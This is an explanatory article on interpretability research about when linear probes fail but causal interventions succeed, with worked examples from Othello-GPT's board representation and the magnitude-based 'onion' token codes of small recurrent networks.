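# When linear probes fail but causal interventions succeed: evidence of nonlinear representations in neural networks

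## Linear probes, causal interventions and the linear representation hypothesis

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. They have two main methods for testing whether a network represents some fact, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They can train a small separate model to predict the fact from the numbers, or they can change the numbers while the network is running and see whether the output changes to match.

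Sometimes a linear probe fails to find a fact in a network, but a causal intervention on that fact succeeds. A natural explanation is that the network represents the fact nonlinearly, so a linear probe cannot detect it. Whether this is right matters for other networks too, because most current tools for inspecting networks look only for linear representations and could miss any others.

### Activations and probes

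An activation, or hidden state, is the vector h that a network computes at one layer and position while processing an input. In a language model, each position corresponds to one token, which is a word or part of a word. The vector has a few dozen dimensions in toy networks and thousands in large language models.

Probing, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews critically, rests on a simple idea: train a classifier to predict some property of the input from the activations. A linear probe does this with weighted sums alone. For a property with several classes, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use the form

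p(y | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b)

where h̄ is the average activation, W holds one row of weights per class, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For a numerical property the probe is ŷ = wᵀ(h − h̄) + b₀, which amounts to reading off how far the activation lies along the direction w.

A nonlinear probe has at least one nonlinear step between the activation and the prediction. It is usually a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), such as ŷ = W₂ max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The nonlinear step lets the probe fit labels that a linear probe cannot. For example, suppose an activation encodes two yes/no facts, one along each of two axes, and the label is whether exactly one of them is true. The four possible cases sit at the corners of a square, with the two "yes" corners diagonally opposite. No straight line separates the "yes" corners from the "no" corners,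 so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four cases correctly, while an MLP with two hidden units can classify all four.

A large enough probe, however, may learn the task itself, so that its score reflects the probe's own computation more than what the network computed. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) discusses this concern. One partial remedy is to train a second probe on a control task, which uses the same inputs but gives each word type a random label, and subtract its score from the first probe's. Wang and colleagues measure decodability by this difference, called selectivity.

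A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found, because networks also encode a lot of information incidentally. In experiments with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports probes that performed well above chance on a property that occurred as random noise and was irrelevant to the network's task. A probe's weights are also an unreliable guide to which features affect the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness and found that the features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones driving the model's behaviour, which they could identify only by intervening.

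### Three strengths of intervention

A causal intervention edits an activation while the network runs to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The less an edit changes the activation, the more we can learn from its success about how the network encodes information.

The coarsest edit, activation patching, replaces a whole activation. The researcher runs the network on a source input and stores the activation at one layer and position, then runs the network on a base input and overwrites the activation at the same place with the stored one. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used this method on an image model they had fine-tuned to count black shapes on a grid. They ran the model on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed. When they moved the remaining shape's activation in the middle layers from the two-shape run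 into the one-shape run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although that shape was present in both images.

Successful whole-activation patching shows that the activation carries relevant information and that later layers use it, but not how the activation encodes that information. For any invertible recoding φ of the activation, linear or nonlinear, swapping all the recoded coordinates and then undoing the recoding gives φ⁻¹(φ(h_source)) = h_source, which is the same edit as patching the activation directly. Whole-activation patching therefore gives the same result whether the code is linear or nonlinear.

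A more selective edit swaps only a linear subspace, leaving the rest of the base activation alone:

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P projects onto the chosen subspace. If the output changes as predicted, the relevant information lies in that subspace, or at least enough of it does to steer the network.

The edit that assumes the most about how a network encodes information changes one hypothesised feature, and the researcher computes the new value from the hypothesis instead of copying a block of the source activation. It might simply add a multiple of one direction. It might also be nonlinear, as with the onion representations that Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) proposed for small recurrent networks in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, where the size of the edit depends on a token's position in the sequence.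 Such nonlinear edits are rare. The standard methods that Csordás and colleagues list operate on entire vectors, individual dimensions, linear subspaces or linear features from a learned dictionary.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find which subspace to swap. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm, with intermediate variables, that the network might be following. The researcher then sets one of those variables to the value it takes on another input and runs the rest of the algorithm to get the output the network should produce after the matching swap. With the network frozen, DAS uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of activation space so that swapping a fixed set of the rotated coordinates,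 which is called an interchange intervention, produces those outputs as often as possible.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the point of the rotation with a tiny network for the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Rounded to two decimals, its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and its answer is "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. It gets all four inputs right. The hypothesis is that the network holds each input as a separate variable. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and bring the first input across. The algorithm now has two ones, so the answer should become "true".

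Swapping the raw unit h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false" and wrong. The weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which spreads x₁ across both units. Rotating the hidden vector back recovers x₁ and x₂ as its two coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives an output of 0.08, which is "true", as predicted.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts. Under the definition in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. High scores below 1 need careful interpretation. In the AND network, the swap in the wrong basis fails on only one of the sixteen pairings of base and source for the first input, which gives an IIA of 94%. An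 edit that always produced "false" would score 75%. In a less artificial test, on a trained network that compared two pairs of objects, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best search over groups of raw neurons reached 0.60.

The procedure doesn't require a rotation. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable function would work, though it would be harder to implement efficiently. This function is called an alignment map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that choosing a linear one means assuming something about how networks store information.

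### The linear representation hypothesis

That assumption, that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces of activation space, is called the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many features are encoded this way, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Definitions of "linear" also differ, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on which is right.

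The weak form is well supported. Linear probes succeed on a wide range of concepts and models, and adding a single direction to an activation can change behaviour in a targeted way. These results don't establish the strong form, because some concepts could lack a linear code even if many others have one. Smith called the strong form speculative. His essay also attacks the further assumption that each direction has one human-readable meaning, and in a later review of the essay he wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, treats the LRH as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

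A single well-documented nonlinear code is enough to refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis if "all" is meant literally. If it means "the vast majority", one case is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which then depends on how common such codes are.

### Four combinations of results

Each test can come out positive or negative, and Huang and Chang's counting network provides an example of all four combinations. The network has tokens for image patches and a summary token from which it produces its answer. Probes were trained to read the total count from each kind of token.

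| Linear probe | Intervention | Usual reading | In the counting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Linearly coded and used | Summary token, final layers |
| Succeeds | No effect | Present but unused | Object tokens, final layers |
| Fails | No effect | Absent at this place | Summary token, early layers |
| Fails | Succeeds | Nonlinearly coded and used | Object tokens, middle layers |

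The readings, including "present but unused", are rules of thumb and can mislead. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder variants of the task, a probe's estimate of the nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, yet removing the depth directions did not reduce the network's accuracy. Cutting the attention link from a closing bracket to its opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for cutting a random link. However, further edits inside the computation that decides where attention goes showed that the decoded directions took part in it. The removal result therefore shows that the network could do without these directions, but not that they were unused.

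The bottom row of the table, where the probe fails and the intervention succeeds, doesn't establish a nonlinear code either. Linear probes recovered little of the count from object tokens in the middle layers of the counting network, yet the answer changed when Huang and Chang moved those tokens between images. In further tests, moving one object's token from a four-object source image into a one-object base image raised the answer to 2, but moving three tokens together never raised it to 4. The tokens pushed the answer towards the source count without carrying the count itself. A partial signal being passed to another part of the network explains both the weak probe and the effective patch.

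### The inference under test

The argument is that if a linear probe fails but a causal intervention succeeds, the representation is nonlinear. The successful intervention appears to show that the information is present, which would leave only its format to explain the probe's failure.

How well a successful intervention supports a nonlinear representation depends on the type of intervention. Patching a whole activation can work however the information is encoded, so it shows only that the activation carries the information. If swapping a linear subspace succeeds, the information lies in that subspace, and any nonlinearity is limited to how values are arranged within it. Only an edit that uses a specific nonlinear formula gives direct evidence of a nonlinear representation, and even then linear edits should be shown to fail on the same network.

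A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. In the earlier example of an activation with two yes/no facts on separate axes, suppose the network's output depends on whether exactly one fact is true. A linear probe for "exactly one" fails, but flipping either fact along its axis changes the output as predicted. Both premises of the argument therefore hold, yet the conclusion is false of the variables the network stores, since each has its own direction. Linear probes trained on the two facts separately would have found both.

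A linear probe can also fail because its target has too few dimensions. If the twelve hours of a clock are evenly spaced around a circle in activation space, a linear probe that predicts the hour as a number from 0 to 11 can explain at most about 63% of the variance, because it can't fit the jump from 11 back to 0. A linear probe that predicts the sine and cosine of the hour's angle recovers both exactly. This is relevant to the circular features that researchers have found for days and months in language models.

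Whether a probe appears to fail can also depend on how it is scored. Suppose a probe reads each item of an eight-item sequence correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It gets the whole sequence right only 43% of the time, so the same probe looks good when scored by item and poor when scored by exact match. Sharma and colleagues found a real case where the choice of measure mattered. On strings longer or more deeply nested than those in training, their probes' predictions remained positively correlated with the true values, but R², the share of variance explained, turned negative. The predictions still ranked cases roughly in order, but their absolute values were less accurate than guessing the average.

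An under-trained probe is harder to detect. Huang and Chang trained on one object token from each of 750 images, and the activations had 768 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise badly. The shortage of data cannot fully explain why the object-token probes failed, because probes trained on the same amount of data scored above 90% on the summary token, but the object-token probes could have missed a faint linear signal. Comparing them with a nonlinear probe would not resolve this, since larger probes need even more data.

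A linear probe can fail even when the code is linear by construction, if features are crowded into too few dimensions. For example, three yes/no features can share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and at most one feature on at a time. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions. A reading along one direction gives 1 when its own feature is on and −½ when either neighbour is, so no linear regression recovers the feature exactly, but setting negative readings to zero does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the general point that linear representation does not imply linear accessibility, the property that a linear function of the activation recovers a feature's value with little error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for features that some decoder can recover to a set tolerance but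 no linear decoder can.

Better labels, a richer target, a fairer score and more data are all easy to try. A harder problem is that an intervention can work for the wrong reason, which weakens the half of the argument that was supposed to be secure. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reviews the criticism that a subspace edit may change behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature. Defenders of the method reply that such illusions may come from how the critics ran their evaluations, and that they depend on what one means by a cause.

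Geiger and colleagues found a milder version in their own results. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Swapping a 256-dimensional subspace for the relation between the two words reached an IIA of 1.00. A second search split that subspace into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 0.98. The original swap had therefore transferred the identities of both words, and the relation between them only as a result.

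This problem gets worse as the alignment map becomes more flexible. With a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which had never learned the task. A high IIA from such a map is therefore weak evidence about what a network learned in training, whether or not a linear probe succeeds.

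## The Othello board: a nonlinear finding that became linear after relabelling

A small network trained on the board game Othello provided the first well-known case in which a linear probe failed but an intervention succeeded. The researchers who built the network concluded in 2022 that it represented the board nonlinearly. A year later, other researchers changed the probe's labels and found a linear code for the board in the same network.

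In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs several squares away, and the same disc can flip many times in a game, so working out the board's state from a list of moves takes a fair amount of computation.

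### A network trained only on moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. Its input is a list of the squares played, in order, with one token per move. The input does not include the colours of the discs, the rules or the shape of the board.

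The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

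Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are where, so a network this accurate might well keep track of the board. To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the probes' error rates, in per cent, after each layer:

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, trained network | Two-layer MLP, untrained network | Two-layer MLP, trained network |
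|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. The linear probe did better even on an untrained network, and training the network lowered the probe's error by only five to seven percentage points. The MLP probe's error fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. An MLP of this size therefore couldn't work out the board by itself from the traces of the moves that an untrained network preserves.

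### Editing the board through the nonlinear probe

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used what the MLP probe had found. They picked one square, chose a new state for it, and adjusted the activation until the probe reported the altered board B′. Each adjustment was a step of gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activation, p is the trained probe, α is the step size, and L is a loss that shrinks as the probe's output approaches B′. This procedure changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training a probe. They edited the activation at the latest move in the game, starting at a middle layer and repeating the edit at every later layer, because later layers otherwise bring back information from before the edit.

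For an altered board with N legal moves, the researchers compared the network's N highest-ranked moves with the legal ones and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a real game, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Over another 1,000 that no sequence of legal moves can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to one of these impossible boards, yet its predictions after the edit almost always followed the rules.

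The linear probe had failed, the MLP probe had succeeded, and edits made through the MLP probe changed the network's moves as predicted. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The edits were strong evidence that the network used a representation of the board, but much weaker evidence about whether that representation was linear, since gradient descent can find an edit that works in either case.

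### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda re-examined the network and noticed a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to respond to different board colours depending on the move. On odd-numbered moves it responded when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 belongs to the player about to move.

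In Othello, the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A network that only has to predict legal moves therefore needs to know whether each disc belongs to the player to move or the opponent, but not its colour.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically on Li and colleagues' network. They replaced the labels black, white and empty with mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. With the old labels, their linear probes never exceeded 75.0% accuracy. With the new ones, accuracy rose from 90.9% in the earliest layer to 99.6% near the end, above the 98.7% that an MLP probe reached with the old labels. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gave 61.8%.

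Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got almost the same numbers. Across the layers, their linear probes scored between 74.9% and 75.8% on the old labels and rose from 90.8% to 99.5% on the new ones.

The new labels also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a single addition at each layer, x′ = x + αd, where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. On the benchmark of 1,000 cases, this edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 for flipping a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 for removing one. The gradient method reduced them to 0.12 and 0.11. Since the linear edit did at least as well as the nonlinear one, the nonlinear edit's success was not evidence that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear.

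The effect of an edit depends heavily on which layers are edited. The predictions changed only when Nanda and colleagues edited enough layers. Hazineh and colleagues used a different method, editing one layer at a time, and this worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, even though linear probes were close to their most accurate there. The network has probably already used the board to choose its moves by then. In one-layer networks, Hazineh and colleagues could read the board with linear probes, but editing it didn't change the moves as expected.

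The network may not rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. Editing the board representation still worked at that stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. This suggests that the network uses the representation even when it could partly do without it.

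### Why no line separates black from white

A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of two facts, who owns it and whose turn it is. Write m = +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and t = +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. There are four cases:

| About to move | Owner of the disc | (m, t) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | (+1, +1) | Black |
| Black | Yours | (−1, +1) | White |
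| White | Mine | (+1, −1) | White |
| White | Yours | (−1, −1) | Black |

The colour is black when m and t have the same sign and white when their signs differ, so it depends on the product mt. If the network stores m and t along two separate directions, the four cases form the square from the earlier example of two yes/no facts. A linear probe for colour needs a score am + bt + c that is positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0, so no choice of a, b and c satisfies all four conditions.

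If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe trained with the usual loss ends up with a = b = c = 0 and gives every disc even odds of being black or white. It can still learn which squares are empty. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would have an error rate of about 23.5%. Their linear probes on the trained network had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1%. A probe can therefore reach an accuracy of roughly 75% to 80% with almost no information about disc colour.

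An MLP can compute the missing product of owner and turn, and Nanda speculated that Li and colleagues' MLP probe had done this. Their comparison with an untrained network ruled out that the probe was computing all the flips itself, but it couldn't have revealed this one small extra step. An untrained network doesn't represent who owns each disc, so a probe trained on it has nothing useful to combine with the turn.

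If this explanation is right, a linear probe should be able to read the colour when t is fixed, because the colour is then either m or −m. Nanda tested this by training one probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move, using the original colour labels. Both probes were close to perfect, and their directions were nearly the negatives of each other. When a single probe is trained on both kinds of position, the two directions cancel.

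The relabelling also explains why the earlier edits worked. At any given move the turn is fixed, so changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner. An edit aimed at colour could succeed by moving the activation along the ownership direction, because both changes result in the same legal moves.

### How much the activations add

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what one could predict from simpler information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring it against two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a chosen set of simple facts about the input, and the ceiling is the best score available from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of that gap it covers:

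U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg's richest set of simple facts includes whether anyone has played on a square, which player did so, and how many moves ago, but leaves out all flips. The headroom therefore measures how much a probe could gain from information about flips, the difficult part of tracking the board.

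On the black/white/empty labels, placement alone gave a floor accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe on the activations scored below this floor, at 0.74, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.89, closing 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. On the mine/yours/empty labels, the floor was 0.81 and a linear probe scored 0.99, closing 92% of the gap.

A raw comparison like this can understate what the activations add, because a network may discard simple facts while adding difficult ones. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. This representation would predict parts of speech less well than a plain list of words, although it holds exactly the information the list lacks. The paper therefore trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on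 the baseline and the activations together, then subtracts the first score from the second. The difference, or conditional gain, measures what the activations add.

Garg applied this to Othello-GPT with linear probes throughout:

| Input to the linear probe | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Disc placement only | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activations only | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Disc placement and activations | 0.767 | 0.989 |
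| Conditional gain | −0.001 | 0.180 |

With the relative labels, a linear probe can recover from the activations nearly everything that placement leaves out, but with the colour labels it can recover none of it.

Despite that zero, the activations do contain some information about colour after flips, since the nonlinear probe recovered some. The baseline is also a problem, because Garg's placement features record who played each disc relative to the player about to move, so a linear model predicting colour from them faces much the same exclusive-or. Combining two sources that both describe ownership doesn't give a linear probe the product it needs. The size of the headroom also depends on the features, and Garg notes that a baseline that roughly approximated flips would raise the floor. That would shrink the apparent contribution of the activations, but it probably wouldn't reverse the contrast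 between the two sets of labels.

### What the relabelling settled

Nanda recounts that two researchers had predicted different outcomes. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, thought the MLP probe was doing some computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello paper, expected a genuinely nonlinear one. Wattenberg later co-wrote the paper that found the linear code. Nanda took the result as moderate evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, which seems about right for one successful prediction on a toy network.

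Li and colleagues' measurements were correct, and Nanda and colleagues present their own results as an addition to them. The network has no usable linear code for black and white. The mistake was to infer from this that it represents the board nonlinearly. To predict colour, the probe had to recover a combination of the network's variables, so it failed because of the choice of labels, not the geometry of the code.

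A researcher who is free to choose the labels could describe almost any code as linear, which might make the linear view too easy to defend. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this concern. They imagine a network that calculates gravitational force and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

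In Othello, though, there are good reasons to prefer labelling pieces by owner rather than by colour. The rules depend on ownership and treat the colours symmetrically. Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. also both found attention heads, the components that move information between positions, that draw only on the current player's past moves or only on the opponent's. These heads are evidence about how the network computes the board that doesn't depend on how well any probe scores.

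Later experiments also support the relative labels. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a linear probe with 99.4% accuracy after layer 5. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, its accuracy was only 33%, so the network doesn't seem to keep a second linear copy of the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on Othello variants, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked on each variant. In networks trained on two games at once, the directions learned from one game could be used to edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions.

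The linear directions do share structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced the 192 independent directions, one for each state of each square, with a probe that learns shared parts: a vector r for each square, a vector f for each of the three states, and a linear map M that turns the activation h into a matrix. The probe scores each square and state as rᵀM(h)f. It matched the 99% accuracy of ordinary linear probes with just over half as many parameters, and edits based on it left almost no errors. Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer, compositional structure. Even so, once the probe has learned r and f, each score is a linear function of h. The extra structure is in how the directions relate to one another, and a linear probe can still read every square.

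## Token sequences stored by magnitude in small recurrent networks

In the Othello case, an MLP probe recovered the board when a linear probe could not, and a linear probe later succeeded with better labels. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a list of tokens are harder to probe. Csordás and colleagues found that these networks repeated the list almost perfectly, but neither a linear probe nor an MLP probe could recover it from the activation that stored it. An edit that assumed each token's position was encoded as a magnitude changed single tokens as predicted.

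### The repeat task

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one token at a time and carries information forward in a hidden state, which it updates at every step. Csordás and colleagues gave their networks random sequences of one to nine tokens from a set of 30, with repeats allowed. After a special token marked the end of the sequence, the network had to output the same tokens in the same order. During output, each token the network produced became its next input, which is called autoregressive feedback.

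The network can't access the input sequence while producing output, so all the information required for the output must be in h_L, the hidden state after the last of the L tokens. The question is how h_L encodes the sequence.

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), an RNN design that updates its state as follows:

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)

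u_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h(r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b_h)

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here x_t is a learned vector for the current token, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector u_t is a candidate for the new state, and r_t controls how much of the old state goes into it. The update gate z_t, which matters most here, sets how much of each entry, or channel, of the hidden state the candidate replaces, from none at 0 to all at 1. A linear output layer then scores the 30 tokens, and the network outputs the highest-scoring one.

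Csordás and colleagues trained networks with hidden states of 48, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 channels on a million sequences, with five training runs at each size. The networks with 48 channels repeated 95% of test sequences without error, those with 64 channels repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated practically all.

### One subspace per position

The first hypothesis, suggested by the linear representation hypothesis, was that the network stores the token at each position in a separate linear subspace. If so, swapping the contents of the third subspace would change the third token and leave the others unchanged.

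To find such subspaces, Csordás and colleagues used a version of DAS that learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. The subspaces could therefore differ in size. A network might well use more dimensions for the first position, since every sequence has a first token but only one in nine has a ninth.

Suppose the base sequence is (e, d, f, c) and the source sequence is (b, g, a, h). If the hypothesis is right, moving the contents of the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source run to the base run makes the network output (b, d, a, c). A swap counts as successful only if the whole output matches this target.

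This worked in the large networks, with an accuracy of 1.00 at 1,024 channels and 0.91 at 512. Accuracy fell to 0.18 at 256 channels, 0.01 at 128, and 0.00 at 64 and 48.

### One subspace per pair

The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams. Feedback would let a network that has just output d find the stored pair beginning with d and output its second token. This rule fails when a token occurs twice, because a sequence like (a, b, a, c) contains both (a, b) and (a, c). The networks repeat such sequences correctly, so bigrams can't be the whole mechanism.

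Changing one token changes two pairs, the one it ends and the one it begins. Csordás and colleagues therefore swapped two pair subspaces together and changed only one token per test. Accuracy rose to 0.97 at 256 channels and 0.54 at 128, but was still only 0.01 at 64 and 48.

The failure at 64 channels counts against both hypotheses. If a network had one subspace per position, swapping a token along with its neighbours would work, so the network would also pass the test for pairs. The first test changed about half the tokens at once, which made it harder to pass, but the small networks also failed the second test, which changed only one token.

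### Magnitude as position

Csordás and colleagues then examined the update gates. In a network with 1,024 channels, each channel's gate closed sharply, and different channels' gates closed at different points in the sequence. A channel whose gate closes just after the third token stores that token, so each position has its own set of channels.

In a network with 64 channels, all the gates closed gradually and together. To see what this does, suppose the gate has the same value in every channel, 1 for the first token, 0.3 for the second and 0.1 for the third, and ignore the effect of the old state on the candidates. The update rule then gives

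h₁ = u₁

h₂ = 0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂

h₃ = 0.63u₁ + 0.27u₂ + 0.1u₃

All three tokens are now in the same channels, and each has a smaller weight than the one before. This led to the third hypothesis, that the network stores tokens in an onion representation, in which a token's direction gives its identity and its magnitude gives its position. The name refers to how the network would read the sequence, by peeling off the largest layer, then the next.

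An onion code needs only 30 directions, one per token, whereas a code that gives every token a different direction at every position needs 30 × 9 = 270. The 30 directions could all be at right angles to one another in a space of 48 or 64 dimensions.

### A worked example

Csordás and colleagues built a toy network that uses this code by design. It adds the first token's vector to its memory at full size and multiplies the scale by 0.4 for each later token. After the sequence (a, b, c), the memory is

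h = a + 0.4b + 0.16c

During output, the scale restarts at −1, so each token the network feeds back to itself cancels its own layer. The toy model learns only the token vectors and the weights of a linear output layer. All five trained copies reached perfect accuracy on the validation set.

Suppose that a, b and c are the three coordinate axes. Then h = (1, 0.4, 0.16), and peeling proceeds as follows:

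| Step | Memory | Largest entry | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.4, 0.16) | 1 | a | a |
| 2 | (0, 0.4, 0.16) | 0.4 | b | 0.4b |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.16) | 0.16 | c | 0.16c |

To replace b with c in the second position, subtract b and add c at the second position's scale:

h′ = h + 0.4(c − b) = a + 0.56c

The memory is now (1, 0, 0.56). The network outputs a and subtracts it, which leaves 0.56c. It then outputs c and subtracts 0.4c, which leaves 0.16c, so it outputs c again. The result is (a, c, c), as intended. The edit fails with the wrong scale. Adding c − b at full size gives (1, −0.6, 1.16), and the network outputs c first instead of a.

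The example also shows why swapping a subspace doesn't work. In a + 0.56c, the c axis stores the second and third tokens as a single sum, 0.4 + 0.16. No direction encodes the second position alone, so a swap along any direction can disturb several positions.

The scale factor γ has to be below 0.5 because the first remaining token must outweigh all later ones combined. In the worst case, every later token is the same, and their weights add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which approaches γ/(1 − γ). This is less than 1 only if γ is less than 0.5. With γ = 0.4, the later tokens add up to at most 0.67. With γ = 0.6, the sequence (a, b, b, b) gives b a total of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, so the network wrongly outputs b first. For sequences of at most nine tokens, the exact limit is about 0.501.

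### Editing one token in the trained networks

The trained GRUs might not use a single fixed scale, so Csordás and colleagues learned the scales from data. Their edit replaces the old token at position j with a new one:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

E is a table with one vector for each of the 30 tokens, separate from the GRU's input embeddings. The scale s_j has one entry per channel. Its main part is the exponential gγ^j, and βj + b lets it depart from a pure exponential. E and the vectors g, γ, β and b are learned with the GRU's weights frozen. The formula uses the same 30 token vectors at every position and changes only the scale of each channel.

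These are the accuracies of all three kinds of edit, averaged over five networks of each size:

| Channels | Position subspaces | Pair subspaces | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
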